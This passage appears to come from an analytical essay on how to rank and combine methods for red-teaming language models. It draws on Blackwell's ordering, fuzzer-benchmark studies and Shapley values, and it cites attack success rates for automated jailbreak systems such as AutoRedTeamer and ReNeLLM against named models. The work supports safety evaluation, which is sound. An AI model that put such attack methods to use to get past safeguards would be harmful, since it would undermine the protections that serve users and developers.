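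Neither X nor Y can reproduce the other's combination of detection and false alarm rates. To match Y's 90% detection rate, a team using X would have to flag three quarters of the models that X clears, which would raise its false alarm rate to 76%. To match X's 5% false alarm rate, a team using Y would have to ignore seven of every eight flags, and would then detect only 11% of flaws. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm.

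*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with two states, the comparison depends only on the two error rates. But a method can be better for every decision without being better on both rates. For example, a method that detects 65% of flaws with 24% false alarms detects more than X but also raises more false alarms. A team with X could keep all its flags and also flag one in eight of the cleared models at random. That would give 65% detection with only 17% false alarms, so X is better for every decision.

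If two tests are better than guessing and their error rates are random, dominance ranks a third of pairs and Blackwell's ordering ranks two thirds. In real red-teaming, Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs unranked. Reports have many possible results and flaws differ in kind and size, so the noise must reproduce many probabilities at once. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes the ordering as "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one.

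Restricting the decisions also helps, as restricting the weights did. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which considers only decisions where stronger action is more beneficial in worse states. For example, a developer might delay longer for a more serious flaw. This order ranks more pairs of tests than Blackwell's, but it applies only to tests whose higher results consistently point to worse states.

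Hu and colleagues don't report how often each variant would flag a flawed model or a sound one, so nobody can place A to H in either order. C dominates A on coverage, diversity and realism, but even that doesn't prove that C is more informative.

### Are the criteria good stand-ins?

Most teams can't estimate the value of a test directly, so they use coverage, diversity and realism instead. Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Because bugs are rare and a fuzzer can't find one in code it never runs, researchers often rank fuzzers by code coverage, which is how much of the target's code each one causes to run.

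*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tests whether ranking fuzzers by coverage agrees with ranking them by bugs found. The study ran ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 programs, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, representing 235 distinct bugs. In the programs where fuzzers found bugs, coverage and bug counts had an average rank correlation of 0.91, but the fuzzer rankings by coverage and by bugs had a correlation of only 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, coverage and bug counts usually favoured different fuzzers on 10% to 20% of programs.

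The two correlations are compatible because the higher one includes measurements from throughout each run. Any fuzzer covers more code and finds more bugs the longer it runs, which raises the correlation without showing which fuzzer is better. Similarly, a red team might see the numbers of topics and serious failures rise together as its budget grows, and wrongly conclude that the method that covers the most topics finds the most serious failures.

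*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Böhme co-wrote, changes the interpretation. The team suspected that the bug counts were themselves unreliable. They repeatedly split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed. They did this for the 2022 data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and for new runs on Magma, a suite built around 138 known bugs.

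| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Code coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Code coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted the bug ranking on other programs better than bug counts did. On Magma, a benchmark built to compare fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bug counts did about equally well. When each bug ranking came from only one FuzzBench program, the correlation between the two rankings was just 0.07. An indirect measure can therefore be more useful than a direct count of rare events, and the 0.50 in the earlier study is weaker evidence against coverage than it seemed.

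This is encouraging for red-teaming, but coverage of harm categories differs a lot from code coverage. A fuzzer can run thousands of branches of code before it finds any bug, whereas a harm category counts as covered only after many successful attacks. Harm coverage can also rise in only 14 steps. A red team could use the split-half test by ranking its methods on half of its target models and checking the order on the other half. The choice of targets is likely to matter, since *Fuzzing* (2022) found that the fuzzer LibFuzzer ranked better on sets of smaller programs, while AFL++ ranked better on sets of larger ones.

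The most useful evidence would compare red-teaming scores before release with failures afterwards. Hu and colleagues tested models only in the laboratory. Hsu and Arnesen come closer because they compare models' behaviour in evaluations and in real use, but they do not show which red-teaming method gives the best warning. Neither study can show whether coverage, diversity or realism best predicts failures.

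### When a team can run several methods

For a team that can run two methods, the two highest-ranked are not necessarily the best pair. Blackwell proved that if test X is more informative than test Z, then X combined with a third test is more informative than Z combined with that test, but only if the third test is independent of both. Red-teaming methods often find the same flaws, so their results are not independent.

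Börgers calls one test redundant, given another, if adding it to the other never gives a decision maker better options. Redundancy depends on how the tests' results overlap as well as on how good each test is. A copy of a test's results adds nothing to the original, but an independent second run can add information, even though the copy and the second run are equally good on their own.

Take three methods, P, Q and R, and ten equally serious flaws:

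| Method | Flaws found | Total | Found by no other method | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Q | 1 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| R | 7 to 10 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Q ranks second by its total, but it finds no flaws that top-ranked P misses, so the two together find six. R ranks last but adds the most to P, and together they find all ten.

The number of flaws that a method adds to those already found is its marginal contribution. This depends on which methods the team already has. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages it over every order in which the methods could join:

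φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

Here n is the number of methods, v counts the distinct flaws a set of methods finds, and Sᵢ is the set of methods that joined before method i. The sum runs over all n! orders. P adds six flaws if it joins before Q and one if it joins after, so its average is 3.5. For a simple count of flaws, this divides the credit for each flaw equally among the methods that found it.

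Researchers use the Shapley value to share credit among the programs in an algorithm portfolio, a set of programs that tackle the same problems in different ways. The Shapley value is less suitable for deciding what to run next. Q has a Shapley value of 2.5, but a team that already runs P gains nothing by adding Q. That team should compare the methods' marginal contributions and add R.

The Shapley value also depends on the pool. If someone adds an exact copy of R, the two copies share the credit and R's value falls from 4 to 2, below P's 3.5. As with the copied method under AHP, this change in ranking makes sense for a team assembling a set of methods, but not for a team choosing only one.

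Fuzzing competitions have begun to reward novelty. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) ranked fuzzers by how novel the code they reached was and how reliably they reached it, noting that two fuzzers could reach equal amounts of code with almost no overlap. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) had found that many leading fuzzers had very similar patterns of coverage scores across the test programs, mainly because they shared an underlying design. Variants C to H also share a design, so running several of them may add less than their separate totals suggest. Readers could check this only if Hu and colleagues published which topics each variant found.

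The case for using several methods is stronger when each has diminishing returns. In tests by He and colleagues, the last 90 of ReNeLLM's 100 calls per request raised its success rate by only seven points, so a team might learn more by using some of those calls for a different method.

Some systems already combine methods automatically. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a library of attacks, records how well each combination works and uses the record to choose what to try next. It succeeded on 82% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for the best rival, but on GPT-4o it reached 69% and the best rival 76%. Choosing by past success also differs from choosing by marginal contribution, because a combination that keeps succeeding may keep finding the same flaw.

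The same question arises when a developer considers replacing human testers with software. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their automated system with manual testing by experts on the model GPT-OSS-20B. With the same query budget, the system found 47 vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. They don't report how many vulnerabilities appeared on both lists. Dropping the experts would lose nothing if the system found all 12 of theirs, and 12 of 59 vulnerabilities, about a fifth, if it found none of them.
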